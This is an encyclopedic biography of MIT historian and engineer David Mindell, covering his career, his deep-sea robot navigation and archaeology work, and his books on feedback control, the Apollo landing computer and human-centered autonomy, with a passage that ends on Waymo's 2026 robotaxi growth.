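# David Mindell: historian of technology, engineer and founder of Humatics

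## Education and career at MIT

David A. Mindell is an electrical engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He studies how people work with partly automated machines, such as undersea robots, aircraft and spacecraft, and has helped build some of them. He holds the Dibner chair in the history of engineering and manufacturing, which belongs to MIT's program in Science, Technology, and Society (STS), a field that studies how science and technology interact with people and institutions. He is also a professor of aeronautics and astronautics. According to his MIT faculty profile, *David A. Mindell*, he has taken part in more than 25 research expeditions at sea, leading some of them, and is an inventor on 34 patents. He is executive chairman of Humatics, a positioning technology company he co-founded in 2015. He also co-founded Unless, which advises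 industrial entrepreneurs and investors, according to the Hertz Foundation's *David Mindell*.

### From Yale to Woods Hole

Mindell gave the fullest account of how he came to hold such an unusual pair of posts in *David A. Mindell PhD ’96*, a September 2010 interview with Karen Arenson for MIT's Infinite History series of oral histories. His father, an electro-optical engineer, used to bring discarded laboratory equipment home for the family to repair. Mindell began programming in seventh grade, but he found software alone too cut off from the world and started probing the back of the computer with a voltmeter. Around 1981 his father's employer changed owners, and his father was out of work at fifty. Mindell concluded that a big company could abandon anyone, and he never wanted a career in one.

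Mindell passed over MIT as an undergraduate because he thought it too narrow. He chose Yale, which let students major in engineering without enrolling in a separate engineering school, and graduated in 1988 with a BS in electrical engineering and a BA in literature. He wrote his literature thesis on *Gravity's Rainbow*, a novel about wartime rockets by Thomas Pynchon, who had been an engineer before he was a writer. People admired his combination of engineering and literature but warned him that he would have to choose one someday. He decided to keep both and see what happened.

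Mindell first spent a year as a ski instructor in Colorado while doing some consulting for Xerox, where he had spent his college summers. He turned down places in graduate programs in science writing, English and the history of consciousness. Aerospace attracted him, but most of the jobs were in defense work at large corporations. He spent a year persuading the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts to hire him, and there he built computers, sonars and other electronics for undersea robots. He planned to spend only about five years doing serious engineering. He changed his mind about doctorates because his mentor at Woods Hole, the MIT-trained engineer Dana Yoerger, had one and knew how to use it on real machines.

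### The doctorate and its vocabulary

Mindell's undergraduate adviser had told him to look up Leo Marx, who had written the standard book on technology and literature, and had said it was time somebody made that book obsolete. Marx was at MIT, where the historian of technology Merritt Roe Smith was running a lively new doctoral program in STS. Mindell entered the program in 1991, keeping his Woods Hole job half-time and a small consulting practice. He had planned to do literary and cultural studies with Marx but switched to history, partly because he already had a degree in literature and wanted to learn something new. He also worked with Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology visiting from the University of Pennsylvania.

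The engineer Thomas Sheridan, a leading thinker about machines that people control from a distance, supplied the other half of Mindell's training. Sheridan had taught Yoerger, and the Woods Hole laboratory had adopted Sheridan's approach, so Mindell had been using his ideas for years without knowing whose they were. Sheridan's class at MIT led Mindell to read the history of cybernetics, the postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines. MIT News' *Four faculty members are appointed to professorships* described his dissertation in 1996 as a history of feedback control and computing from 1916 to 1945.

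Feedback control means measuring a machine's output, comparing it with the goal and correcting the difference. A ship's autopilot reads the compass, turns the rudder by an amount that depends on the difference between the ordered heading and the actual one, and then reads the compass again. Timing is the difficulty, because a correction that comes too late or too strongly swings the ship past the ordered heading, and the next correction may swing it further the other way.

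In remote operation, a person controls a machine from a distance. A remotely operated vehicle is a robot, usually underwater, that people steer through a cable or other link. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without moment-to-moment human commands. It comes in degrees, and one machine can combine these forms of control. For example, a robot near the seabed might hold its own depth by feedback while a pilot on the ship above guides it toward a wreck.

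Mindell thinks many engineers wrongly picture autonomy as being "alone in the world." In a 2019 interview with MIT News, he traced this picture partly to military research sponsors, who wanted robots that needed no infrastructure. He said that might suit a battlefield, but a car on a public road already depends on lane markings, signs and other people, and its designers should acknowledge this. His alternative is human-centered autonomy, which means automation built around the people who direct it, work beside it and depend on it.

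### A chair for teaching history to engineers

Mindell had not planned to be a professor. He thought he might go into business, or to Washington to work on technology policy, and he applied for an academic post only when MIT created one that suited him. The offer took a year to come through. He became an assistant professor in STS on July 1, 1996, the year he received his PhD, and held the Dibner chair from the start.

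The donors were David Dibner, an engineer who had run his family's electrical-connector company, and his wife Frances. In *David Dibner*, the Society for the History of Technology's 2006 memorial, the historian Alex Roland recalled that Dibner was fascinated by the workings of machines and the minds of their inventors, and endowed the professorship to support the kind of history he and Frances liked best. According to Mindell, the family first wanted a chair in the business school, but Smith persuaded them to place it in STS. He says the family and Smith defined the job to include teaching across STS and the engineering school.

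Mindell arrived prepared to argue that engineers needed context and culture, but he never had to. He asked the electrical engineering and computer science department what educational problems it had. The department had recently started a five-year master's degree meant to broaden its students, but had found that for many of them breadth meant taking signal processing as well as computer languages. According to MIT News' *Course looks at real-world influences on development of technology* (December 1997), the department wanted its master's students to learn how engineering works outside the classroom, to work in teams and to communicate better. The resulting course was "The Structure of Engineering Revolutions," a title that plays on Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Mindell first taught it that fall with the computer scientist Charles Leiserson.

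The course used case histories, as business schools do, but the students wrote them. Each group took one machine or company and tried to reconstruct the choices its engineers had faced. In the first year the subjects included RSA encryption, the spreadsheet, magnetic core memory and Thinking Machines, a computer company founded in 1983 that went bankrupt in 1994.

Mindell suggested the Apollo Guidance Computer as a topic to five graduate students, partly to see how it would go, and later wrote a book on it. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the computer to navigate to the Moon. The students read the laboratory's documents and press coverage from the time, and interviewed some of the designers. They found that the project's engineers and administrators had fought over control. The engineers believed that the computer could recalibrate itself, while the administrators wanted the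 astronauts to take part. Under the compromise, the astronauts adjusted the computer's information about its location using optics that the computer itself controlled, which the students called an illusion of control. They were less sure whether the computer could have flown a whole mission without outside correction. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology who came to comment, said that the designers had endorsed integrated circuits by choosing them while they were still immature, and that this had helped the technology develop.

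The method was settled by 2001. According to the syllabus in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions* (2001), lectures filled roughly the first half of the term, with readings that included Bruno Latour on how to follow scientists and engineers at work and Clayton Christensen on why successful firms miss new technologies. Group projects took up the rest of the term. Each group started with some books, papers and telephone numbers, submitted a research plan, and wrote a joint history of about 6,000 words, which counted for half the grade. Students interviewed inventors, read laboratory notebooks and evaluated patents.

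Both teachers praised the first year's results, but Leiserson's willingness to teach the course again is better evidence that it worked. Mindell remembered him saying on the first day that he was not particularly interested in that sort of thing, yet the two taught the course together several more times. Mindell kept it going for five or six years. The students put about fifty case studies on the web, and one of them, on the computer-game company Infocom, grew into a published book. By 2010 Mindell had not taught the course for a while, though former students were teaching it at other universities.

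In 2001, MIT named Mindell a MacVicar Faculty Fellow, a ten-year honor for undergraduate teaching. He told Arenson that he did not much like classroom teaching and had never learned well that way. He preferred seminars and projects, and took students to sea.

### One professor, two departments

Mindell holds a dual appointment at MIT, which makes him a working member of two departments, with meetings and teaching in both. MIT professors quite often hold a joint appointment instead, which he described as more or less a courtesy that puts a second department's name on the letterhead. His dual appointment began in the Engineering Systems Division, which was forming when he was a junior professor and wanted to bring the social sciences into engineering. Its founders, whom he described as "a little on the gray side", began dropping by his office to chat. He joined in informally but waited until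 he had tenure to take the formal post, so that only STS would judge him. By 2005 he was also associate professor of engineering systems, according to the speaker's biography for *Digital Apollo*, a conference talk he gave in Washington that year. Around 2009 he moved the engineering half of his appointment to aeronautics and astronautics, where it has remained.

Mindell's engineering colleagues told him they had made an exception in giving him a dual appointment in engineering and the humanities because "when we scratch you, you bleed like an engineer." He had earned that reputation partly by continuing to build sonars. To understand spread-spectrum signals, which cover a wide band of frequencies so that a receiver can time their arrival precisely despite noise and echoes, he taught himself from a textbook and mathematical software, then built a sonar that used them. He said the dean of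 engineering made those involved in the appointment sign a paper promising never to do it again. In 2019, Mindell was still the only MIT professor with a dual appointment in engineering and the humanities.

Mindell headed STS for five years. When Arenson interviewed him during that period, he was 44 and the next older faculty member was 62. One other tenured professor was a few years younger than him, and there were five junior faculty, the most the program had had in his time there. He saw much of his job as getting them what they needed for their work. He wanted STS to behave more like aeronautics and astronautics, where some people failed the exams and nobody was promoted for being nice.

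In 2008 Susan Hockfield, then MIT's president, put Mindell in charge of the steering committee for the university's 150th anniversary in 2011. The committee began work that fall, as the financial crisis struck, and some of its wilder ideas were dropped. It settled on six symposia about large problems, beginning with economics and finance, because it thought departmental histories would interest only the departments. Mindell had asked for a copy of every book ever written about MIT, received about two shelves of them, and organized a course with Smith so that he would have to read them.

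### The case for two disciplines

Mindell believed that engineering could serve as a new liberal arts education if students learned it together with substantial humanities and social sciences. He argued that MIT's engineers did well for some years after graduating but then failed to rise into the upper ranks of management or public life. He gave no figures to support this, but suggested counting the engineers in Congress. His proposed remedies included teaching the history and applications of physics as part of the subject, and rethinking whom MIT admits.

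Mindell had already tried to change the General Institute Requirements, the subjects that every undergraduate must take. He and many colleagues worked on this for years, but he said the effort "went pretty close to nowhere" because too few people wanted change at the right moment. All students took the same science subjects but chose different ones in the humanities, and he thought they learned from the scheduling, and even from the classrooms, which kind of knowledge counted. He told Arenson that he had grown less hopeful over the previous seven or eight years, and that MIT's history made him even less hopeful because earlier generations had rejected similar ideas. Arenson objected that MIT had built first-rate departments outside science and engineering. Mindell agreed about economics and linguistics but said that the humanities had been harder.

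Nine years later, when MIT was setting up a new College of Computing, he made the argument again as advice students could follow on their own. He told MIT News that they should "pick two" disciplines, one from the core of technology and one from the core of the humanities. He prefers "dual disciplinary" to "interdisciplinary" because a discipline gives an undergraduate structure, conventions and a professional identity, and he fears that a blended program would amount to engineering with some dabbling in social implications. The two ways of thinking will sometimes conflict, which he considers useful because it raises questions that neither would raise alone. At other times, work in one discipline inspires work in the other. He said his historical research on the Apollo computer inspired much of his later engineering work on precise navigation.

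Mindell's career is good evidence that one person can do this but weak evidence that many will, because it took a double major, several years at Woods Hole, a doctorate and a chair whose terms suited him almost exactly. STS also hired other scholars trained in two fields, including the physicist David Kaiser and the physician David Jones. But MIT had made only one such dual appointment by 2019, so its students had few examples to follow, regardless of what they were taught.

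In 2026 Mindell still held both professorships, according to the faculty list in MIT's *Science, Technology, and Society* (2026), which also names Eden Medina as head of STS and Smith among the emeriti. The course listing there shows him teaching one graduate subject in the program in 2026–27, an introduction to the history of technology in the spring. Three others that he teaches or shares are not offered that year: a research seminar on technology and the future of work, a course on starting companies in aerospace and transport, and "Engineering Apollo," in which students still work in teams on part of the Moon project's history.

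## Deep-sea robots and the archaeology of shipwrecks

Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole as a junior engineer in 1988. Robert Ballard, known for discovering the wreck of the *Titanic* in 1985, had founded the laboratory with the engineer Skip Marquet. The laboratory's main machine was Jason, a remotely operated vehicle that weighed about 1,200 kilograms and could work at depths of up to 6,000 meters. Jason was mostly finished when Mindell arrived, and he helped rebuild it and make it operational. Most ocean engineers had trained in mechanics, so the laboratory had few people who could both build electronics and program. Mindell was also its most junior and cheapest engineer, which got him a place on the most exciting trips.

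Jason had very little computing power. Mindell wrote in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, that Jason's computer could switch the lights and instruments, turn on the thrusters and do some housekeeping. Video and data went up optical fibers to the ship, where a computer did the feedback calculations, even those for holding Jason at a constant depth. The main cable ran from the ship to Medea, a small camera sled, and a tether connected Medea to Jason. Because ship, sled and robot had to move together, the team connected the ship's positioning system to Jason's control room, where the navigator could move the ship a few meters with one click. Mindell usually took the navigator's watch.

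His early technical papers grew out of this work. Yoerger's 2018 CV lists three that he and Mindell wrote together: a 1991 paper on dividing a vehicle's control computing among several processors, a 1992 paper on precise navigation at 2,200 meters, and a 1993 paper, with three other authors, on a standard control system called JasonTalk.

### Alvin and Jason

Woods Hole already had Alvin, a submersible that had been diving since the 1960s with a pilot and two scientists aboard. It was down from about eight in the morning until about five, and in the evening the scientists showed everyone else their video. The next day one of them usually went down again with someone new, so each dive let one more person see the seafloor.

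Jason carried nobody and stayed underwater around the clock. A pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a data logger ran it from a van on the ship's deck. The chief scientist sat behind the pilot, and the rest of the scientific party, which could number 40, watched the same screens.

Ballard had predicted that robots would be cheaper and safer than Alvin and would put it out of business. In MIT's 2010 interview, Mindell said that Jason turned out to be neither cheaper nor safer. Working 24 hours a day required three shifts of operators, which made each day at sea expensive. Officials in Washington compared daily rates and did not at first consider hours on the bottom, where Jason did much better. An Alvin dive lasted about nine hours, including the descent and ascent, so Jason could have cost two and a half times as much per day and still been cheaper per hour underwater. Mindell gave no prices.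 His claim that Jason was not cheaper applies to the daily rate and may not hold for the amount of work done.

Jason's crew worked near a steel cable that was under 30,000 pounds of tension and carried 3,500 volts into salt water. Mindell remembered "some very uncomfortable close calls." He thought these dangers were easier to overlook than Alvin's because everyone concentrated on protecting the three people inside a submersible. Alvin also had a very good safety record, so a robot had little room to improve on it.

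The control room changed the science by letting more people discuss what they saw, which surprised Mindell, though he thinks Ballard foresaw it. If an unfamiliar animal appeared on the screens, someone woke the biologist. In Alvin, as Mindell pointed out in a 2015 talk at Google, only the two scientists and the pilot could discuss what they were seeing. Jason's scientists argued and speculated together for days, and came to feel that they were on the seafloor. When somebody bumped a chair, the person in it might believe for a moment that the robot had hit a rock. Ballard called this telepresence. Mindell thinks the conversation produced it as much as the pictures did, since the video was only of ordinary television quality. He was describing his own and his colleagues' experience, and did not compare what scientists discovered with each vehicle.

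### From travel time to position

A pilot can steer by video, but to map a wreck the team must also know where the camera was for each picture. Seawater blocks GPS signals, so navigators use sound. *Towards Precision Robotic Maneuvering, Survey, and Manipulation in Unstructured Undersea Environments* (Whitcomb, Yoerger and colleagues, 1998), which Mindell co-wrote, described the standard method, long-baseline navigation. The crew anchors two or more transponders above the seabed. These devices emit a sound pulse when they receive one. The ship then maneuvers around each transponder, exchanging pulses with it and recording the ship's GPS position, so the crew can work out where the transponder has settled. The crew also lowers an instrument to measure the speed of sound, which varies with depth. The vehicle can then send out a pulse and time the replies, which come back on a different frequency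 from each transponder.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters a second. Suppose that Jason sends a pulse and the first transponder's reply arrives 0.4 seconds later, ignoring any delay inside the transponder. The sound took 0.2 seconds each way, so the transponder is 300 meters away. A second transponder, 500 meters east of the first, replies after 0.533 seconds, which puts it 400 meters away. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that everything is at the same depth. (In practice a pressure sensor measures Jason's depth.) If Jason is *x* meters east and *y* meters north of the first transponder, then:

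x² + y² = 300²

(x − 500)² + y² = 400²

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 180, and y is then either 240 or −240. Each distance puts Jason somewhere on a circle around a transponder, and the two circles cross at two points. A third transponder, or a rough idea of where Jason is, shows which point is right.

Sound travels 10 centimeters in about 67 microseconds, so an error that size in the one-way travel time makes the distance wrong by 10 centimeters. If the first distance in the example were 10 centimeters too long, Jason's calculated position at the northern point would shift 6 centimeters east and 8 centimeters north. Echoes can cause much larger errors. A pulse that bounces off the seabed travels farther, and if the computer treats it as the direct pulse, it will place the transponder too far away.

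Navigators also have to trade range against precision. Whitcomb and colleagues reported that a system using 12-kilohertz sound worked at up to 10 kilometers, with a precision of 0.1 to 10 meters. Two of the paper's four authors had developed a 300-kilohertz system called Exact, which was precise to less than a centimeter. It reached only about 100 meters because seawater quickly absorbs high-frequency sound.

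In June 1997 the team tried to improve the long-range system, using Jason at a depth of about 850 meters. They added a Doppler sonar, which measures the vehicle's speed over the seabed from the change in pitch of the echoes. A computer can add up that motion to estimate position, but small errors accumulate, so the team used the transponders to correct the slow drift. The typical error fell from about half a meter to between 6 and 8 centimeters, and the system updated the position every 0.4 seconds instead of every 3.

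That was fast enough for a computer to steer. When the team had Jason follow a 5-meter square, the computer kept it within 10 to 20 centimeters of the line, while a human pilot typically kept it within about a meter. But the new system still needed good readings from the transponders, and its errors grew to several meters when those were poor.

Spread-spectrum signals make such readings more reliable. A simple sonar pulse is a short burst of one tone, and noise or an echo can obscure the moment it arrives. A spread-spectrum sonar sends a longer coded pattern across many frequencies. The receiver compares the incoming sound with a stored copy of the pattern, shifting the copy in time until the two match. The wide range of frequencies lets the receiver time the match precisely and distinguish the direct signal from an echo just behind it. The longer pattern also carries more energy than a short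 burst of equal loudness, which helps the receiver detect it through noise.

According to Hydro International's *Marine Sonic Technology Introduces the Next Generation of SHARPS*, a spread-spectrum ranging system supplied for Jason and Medea was precise to 2 microseconds in sea trials, the time sound takes to travel about 3 millimeters in water. Mindell co-wrote *Integrating Precision Relative Positioning into JASON/MEDEA ROV Operations*, which describes how engineers used SHARPS to measure the relative position of the two vehicles despite noise from Jason's hydraulics. He had also licensed a sonar of his own to a company on Cape Cod as a graduate student. He did not name the company or say whether that sonar used spread-spectrum signals.

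Mindell's student Brian Bingham worked on the echoes in his MIT thesis, *Precision Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2003), which Mindell supervised with Yoerger and Warren Seering. Bingham developed a map of where in a survey area each kind of false reading was likely. A vehicle could then use its estimated location to judge whether the next reading was direct, an echo or simply wrong. He tested the method on data from one dive by an autonomous vehicle and showed that it was feasible.

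### Skerki Bank and older wrecks

The week Mindell was finishing his dissertation, Ballard called and asked whether he would like to do some archaeology. Their major expedition, in 1997, went to Skerki Bank, a series of shallow reefs about 80 kilometers west of Sicily. Ballard and the archaeologist Anna Marguerite McCann had surveyed a Roman wreck there in 1989. They returned with NR-1, a US Navy nuclear research submarine, which searched for wrecks while Jason recorded them. The navigation trials with the 5-meter square took place on the same expedition.

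The team studied eight wrecks, including the one from 1989. *Deep-Water Shipwrecks Off Skerki Bank*, Stone's (2008) review of the project's final volume, gives their depths as 750 to 800 meters, while the University of Victoria's *The Skerki Bank Deep Water Archaeology Project, 1989, 1997* puts the new ones at around 850. Five were Roman merchant ships, the oldest from about 80–50 BC and the latest from the late fourth century AD. The others were a medieval fishing vessel and two sailing ships from the late nineteenth or early twentieth century.

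To map a wreck, Jason moved slowly back and forth above it, measuring the seabed and the objects on it with sonar while the transponders tracked its position. The resulting three-dimensional maps were accurate to within centimeters. Jason also photographed each site many times, and the team combined the images into a single picture. Jason collected a sample of objects only after this survey, using a specially designed plastic trowel and cushioned hands. Mindell, Yoerger and three colleagues wrote the final volume's account of the mapping.

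One ship held 70 amphoras of 12 types. Stone thought such mixed cargoes were some of the best evidence for small-scale, loosely organized trade, which some scholars consider more important to the Mediterranean economy than large ventures from major centers. Finds so far from shore also cast doubt on the established view that ancient sailors usually avoided deep water.

Mindell was more interested in older ships. He had studied Latin and Bronze Age art at Yale, and felt that there was already plenty of Roman material. To him, a wreck from 800 BC, a period with few written records, was "really tremendously exciting." Off Ashkelon, Israel, he and the team surveyed two Phoenician ships from the eighth century BC. He, Ballard, Yoerger and others published the results in the *American Journal of Archaeology* in 2002. By then, according to an MIT News biography, he had also worked on the wreck of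 the aircraft carrier *Yorktown*, a survey near Sinop on the Black Sea and the turret of the Civil War ironclad *Monitor*.

Later surveys used vehicles without a cable. In 2005 a Greek and American team that included Brendan Foley, another of Mindell's former doctoral students, used an autonomous vehicle called SeaBED to survey two wrecks off the Greek island of Chios. *The 2005 Chios Ancient Shipwreck Survey* (2009) dates one to the fourth century BC and the other to the second or first. SeaBED took more than 7,000 photographs in three hours, and Foley told UNH Magazine that the team had completely surveyed the wreck in 22 hours. Foley's colleagues wrote on an expedition page for NOAA, the US ocean agency, that divers with tape measures and clipboards typically need hundreds of hours underwater to draw a site plan.

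### Archaeology without touch

Mindell said that archaeologists "viciously attacked" the team over Skerki Bank, even on the basis of a single *New York Times* article. Many underwater archaeologists were divers who, by his account, could not imagine doing the work without touching anything. They accused the engineers of not knowing what they were doing.

Other objections concerned whether the researchers had a right to be there. The Italian government called them "pirates," though Foley told UNH Magazine that they had worked legally in international waters. Stone left open whether Italy and Tunisia should have a say over wrecks near their coasts. A 2001 UNESCO convention called for closer collaboration with local authorities, but only 15 countries had ratified it by the time of Stone's review.

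Mindell had been thinking about the problem since 1990, when he worked on a wreck in Lake Ontario with Margaret Rule, who had been chief archaeologist of the English warship *Mary Rose*. On boat rides to the site, she told him that someone would one day find a very important wreck two miles down, and nobody would know how to handle it properly. He felt Skerki Bank had proved her right, although its wrecks were only about half a mile deep.

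He responded to the divers by getting them into a room and asking what it meant to excavate. He said that none of them agreed, and that he could use their disagreement to open up new ways of thinking about the question. He organized the first two conferences at MIT on deep-sea archaeology and led a research group there called DeepArch. In 2001 he and Bingham described an investigation as a series of stages. *Robotic Tools for Deep Water Archaeology* (Bingham and colleagues, 2010) later summarized these as surveying a wide area, identifying targets, studying a site in detail and, as an optional final stage, excavating it. DeepArch was also developing a sonar to image buried wrecks without disturbing them. The group stressed precise measurement because archaeologists interpret a site from the relative positions of its objects.

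The divers disagreed about method, so they had no settled standard to hold the engineers to. But they could still all be right that touch mattered, and their disagreement did not show that a robot could excavate as well as a diver. Stone's review partly supports both sides. He judged the Skerki Bank maps nearly equal to those of a well-published excavation on land, but found the robot's digging very slow and in need of refinement. McCann told Archaeology magazine in 1997 that the new technology let people study deep wrecks while leaving them "virtually undisturbed." That was true of the mapping, but the team had also removed objects.

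Mindell's case is stronger in deeper water. Foley and Mindell (2002), in *Precision Survey and Archaeological Methodology in Deep Water*, put the limit of scuba diving at 50 meters, whereas robots could survey down to 6,000 meters, a range covering 98 percent of the ocean floor. At most of those depths, archaeologists can only use a robot or leave the wreck alone. Leaving it alone may not protect it, because salvage companies can buy similar equipment, and some were already plundering historic wrecks for profit.

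## Books on people and machines

Mindell has written six books, one of them with two co-authors. In 2019 MIT News credited him with five when he had written four, probably because it counted the first one twice. That book, *War, Technology, and Experience Aboard the USS Monitor* (2000), later came out again as *Iron Coffin*. It describes how sailors lived and fought inside the Civil War ironclad. It won the Society for the History of Technology's Sally Hacker Prize, according to Thomas Haigh (2003), who reviewed Mindell's next book, *Between Human and Machine*, for the *Business History Review*.

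### Feedback before Wiener

*Between Human and Machine* (2002), which grew out of Mindell's dissertation, traces the origins of the modern idea of feedback control. Mindell argues that engineers had been developing ideas about feedback control for decades, in separate places and for practical reasons, before Norbert Wiener's work during the Second World War. Wiener, the MIT mathematician who named cybernetics in a 1948 book, worked on a device to predict an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. The usual story began with him, and several historians treated this work as a sharp break with the past.

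Mindell follows four groups. The Ford Instrument Company built machines for aiming naval guns, and Sperry Gyroscope made partly automatic controls for ships, aircraft and antiaircraft guns. Bell Labs developed feedback amplifiers for the telephone network. At MIT, engineers studying electric power networks built the differential analyzer, the most powerful general-purpose analog computer of its day.

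The amplifier shows how much engineers already understood. An amplifier's strength drifts as its parts age, which is a serious problem when a long-distance call passes through many of them. The remedy was to subtract a small fraction of the output from the input. If the bare amplifier multiplies a signal by *A*, and the fraction is *b*, the whole circuit multiplies it by:

A / (1 + Ab)

With A = 100,000 and b = 0.01, the result is 99.9. If the bare amplifier loses half its strength, the result falls only to 99.8. The circuit amplifies much less than the bare amplifier, but its amplification is very steady.

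During the war, the National Defense Research Committee organized scientists' work on weapons for the government. It brought these traditions together, partly in two new MIT laboratories, where engineers came to treat mechanical parts, electronics and human operators as equivalent components of one control system. Wiener's predictor was too complicated to be useful in the war, and the committee dropped it for simpler designs that worked as well. By the time he set out his vision, according to *Between Human and Machine*, the ideas were already spreading through engineering. In his history of the subject, Wiener passed over the engineers and traced cybernetics to nineteenth-century science and philosophy.

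Mindell argues that Wiener, whose brilliance he does not deny, gave a name and a philosophy to something engineers already had. Haigh found this convincing and thought the book excellent, though he noted that Mindell wrongly said nobody had built EDVAC, an early computer. He also thought the book left open why historians should care about cybernetics at all if engineers had their own versions of these ideas and kept using them after 1948. Haigh suggested that it might be better to study cybernetics as intellectual marketing, and thought Mindell had only hinted at this.

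### Pilots and the Apollo computer

The human operators in *Digital Apollo* (2008) are astronauts. Mindell's central question is "in a world of intelligent machines, who is in control?" He starts with an older argument among aviators about whether a pilot should be a "chauffeur", who supervises a stable machine, or an "airman", who actively flies it. Supporters of the X-15 rocket plane credited its success to its pilots. Astronauts in the Mercury spacecraft mainly backed up the automatic systems, while Gemini crews took control once in orbit.

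The book opens with the alarm that nearly ended the Apollo 11 landing. Don Eyles, who had helped write the landing software, explained in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that the fault was stranger than in the popular version, where the computer failed and Neil Armstrong switched it off and landed by skill.

The main job of the lander's computer was to calculate position and speed, calculate steering and throttle commands, and update the displays. It repeated this job every two seconds and had to finish each round before the next began. Early in the descent it had more than 15 percent of its time to spare. Processing data from the landing radar reduced this to about 13 percent. Buzz Aldrin then called up a display that compared the radar's altitude with the computer's own estimate, and the margin fell to 10 percent or less.

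Meanwhile an electrical fault was using up time. The crew had turned on a second radar, meant for finding the command module again, in case they had to abort. Its circuits and the computer's used alternating current of the same frequency, but the two currents were out of step. As a result, the electronics that tracked the antenna's two angles could make no sense of the signals, and sent the computer up to 6,400 pulses a second for each angle. The computer needed 11.7 millionths of a second to count each pulse:

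2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 ≈ 0.15

That was about 15 percent of the computer's time, more than it had to spare. Unfinished rounds of the main job piled up, each using some memory. When the memory ran out, the computer issued alarm 1202, or 1201 for a different block of memory, and restarted its software. The programmers had designed restarts to resume vital work at the last safe point and drop everything else. The first two restarts cleared the backlog and removed Aldrin's display, which ended the overload. Mission control told the crew to continue.

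Lower down, the computer also had to let Armstrong move the landing point, and dropping optional work no longer freed enough time. Three more alarms came within 40 seconds and kept Armstrong's attention inside the cockpit when he would normally have been studying the ground. When he looked out, he saw that the automatic path ended among big rocks, just short of a large crater. At about 650 feet he took over the steering to fly past the crater. This also lightened the computer's load, and the alarms stopped.

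Armstrong took over because of the rocks, and left the computer on. When he moved the joystick, the computer fired the thrusters to tilt the lander, then held it steady when he let go. The computer also throttled the engine to hold a chosen rate of descent, which he could change by one foot per second with each flick of a switch. All six landings ended this way, according to Al Ragsdale's 2019 memo on guidance, navigation and control, *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*. The software also offered a fully automatic landing, which no commander used. NASA had abandoned a third option, with a manual throttle, before Apollo 11 because simulations showed it gave the pilot too much to do.

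According to the publisher's summary of Mindell's book, each commander seized control from the computer. But Ted Spitzmiller, who reviewed the book for the National Space Society, wrote that the computer flew these "manual" landings. Both accounts are partly right, because the commander decided where to land and how fast to descend, and the computer did the rapid work of carrying out those decisions. The astronauts therefore had much more say in the landing than in the navigation task that Mindell's students had called an illusion of control.

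It is harder to say whether the landings needed a pilot. Ragsdale thinks Apollo 11 would probably have crashed on automatic because its navigation was off by about four miles. There is no such evidence for the other five landings. The Space Shuttle could also land itself, but no crew let it do so in 135 flights. Career pilots preferred to fly, so their choice is weak evidence of what the machine could have done. Mindell said he did not mean to take sides, though Spitzmiller suspected a slight bias toward the machine. The book has also been useful to engineers. In *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (2019), a study meant to help designers of NASA's next lander, Dean Eppler called the book the best source on how Apollo's crews and machines worked together.

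### Three myths about robots

*Our Robots, Ourselves* came out on October 13, 2015. In it, Mindell used the history of robots in the deep sea, aviation, war and space to argue about where automation was heading, especially in cars. He thought three myths were misleading people, and Ian Hathaway quotes his definitions of them in a review of the same title.

The first myth is linear progress, in which people do a job directly, then control a robot from a distance, and finally leave the robot to work alone. Undersea vehicles did not follow this path. In MIT News' *Robots and us*, Mindell said that better communications had made full autonomy less useful, because even a little contact with people made the vehicles more effective. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, he said that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than Apollo mainly because their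 computers were less advanced. NASA's digital computer allowed a subtler division of work with the astronauts. Sheridan, his former teacher, had devised a 1-to-10 scale of automation, and Mindell wanted designers to aim for "the perfect 5."

The second is the myth of replacement, in which machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell thinks automation usually changes or moves the work. The US Air Force first imagined its Predator drones flying without human help, but they ended up needing hundreds of people, as he told Robohub in *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017). Geologists still explore Mars, but from mission control, where the rovers can feel like extensions of their own bodies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Our Robots, Ourselves*. On a 1977 dive, Ballard noticed that the microbiologist Holger Jannasch had turned away from the submersible's window to watch the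 camera's picture, because the view was better. Ballard realized scientists could have that view from the surface.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, retold that story in *Nature* and explained the third myth, full autonomy. A machine may run by itself for a while, but people's intentions and assumptions are built into it. On this point, Mindell mainly criticized Google's driverless car. Google considered the human driver the car's least reliable part and had removed the steering wheel. Mindell accepted that it is hard to keep a driver alert and practiced enough to take over, but thought the problem was probably solvable. A car with no driver had to recognize every object, have perfectly updated maps and avoid all software faults, which he doubted anyone could achieve. He expected fully driverless vehicles in "niche applications" such as Disney World, college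 campuses and military bases, and predicted that Google's approach would not be the most successful.

The third myth combines two claims. The first is that people design every machine and choose its purpose. This is certainly true, but no driverless car could disprove it. The second is that people must also help while the machine is running, and evidence can show whether this is true.

Reviewers hardly challenged him on this. Goldberg agreed with him, and Hathaway said he lacked the expertise to judge the argument about Google. In Overcoming Bias' *Missing Engagement*, the economist Robin Hanson reported looking through dozens of reviews in the book's first 75 days and finding no thoughtful reply from anyone who expected rapid automation. A reader answered with a joke about a man waiting at a traffic light who declares that complex systems cannot be automated, then drives off as his automatic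 transmission shifts gears. The objection is fair, since a history of famous robots will tend to leave out automation that has succeeded so completely that people no longer notice it. Mindell's examples also come from settings where the machines are rare and expensive and a roomful of operators adds relatively little to the cost, whereas a taxi company saves a driver's wages on every car it can run without one.

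### Driverless taxis as a test

Google's car project became Waymo, now a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has grown far beyond the niches Mindell had in mind. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was running a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026. By November it was providing more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

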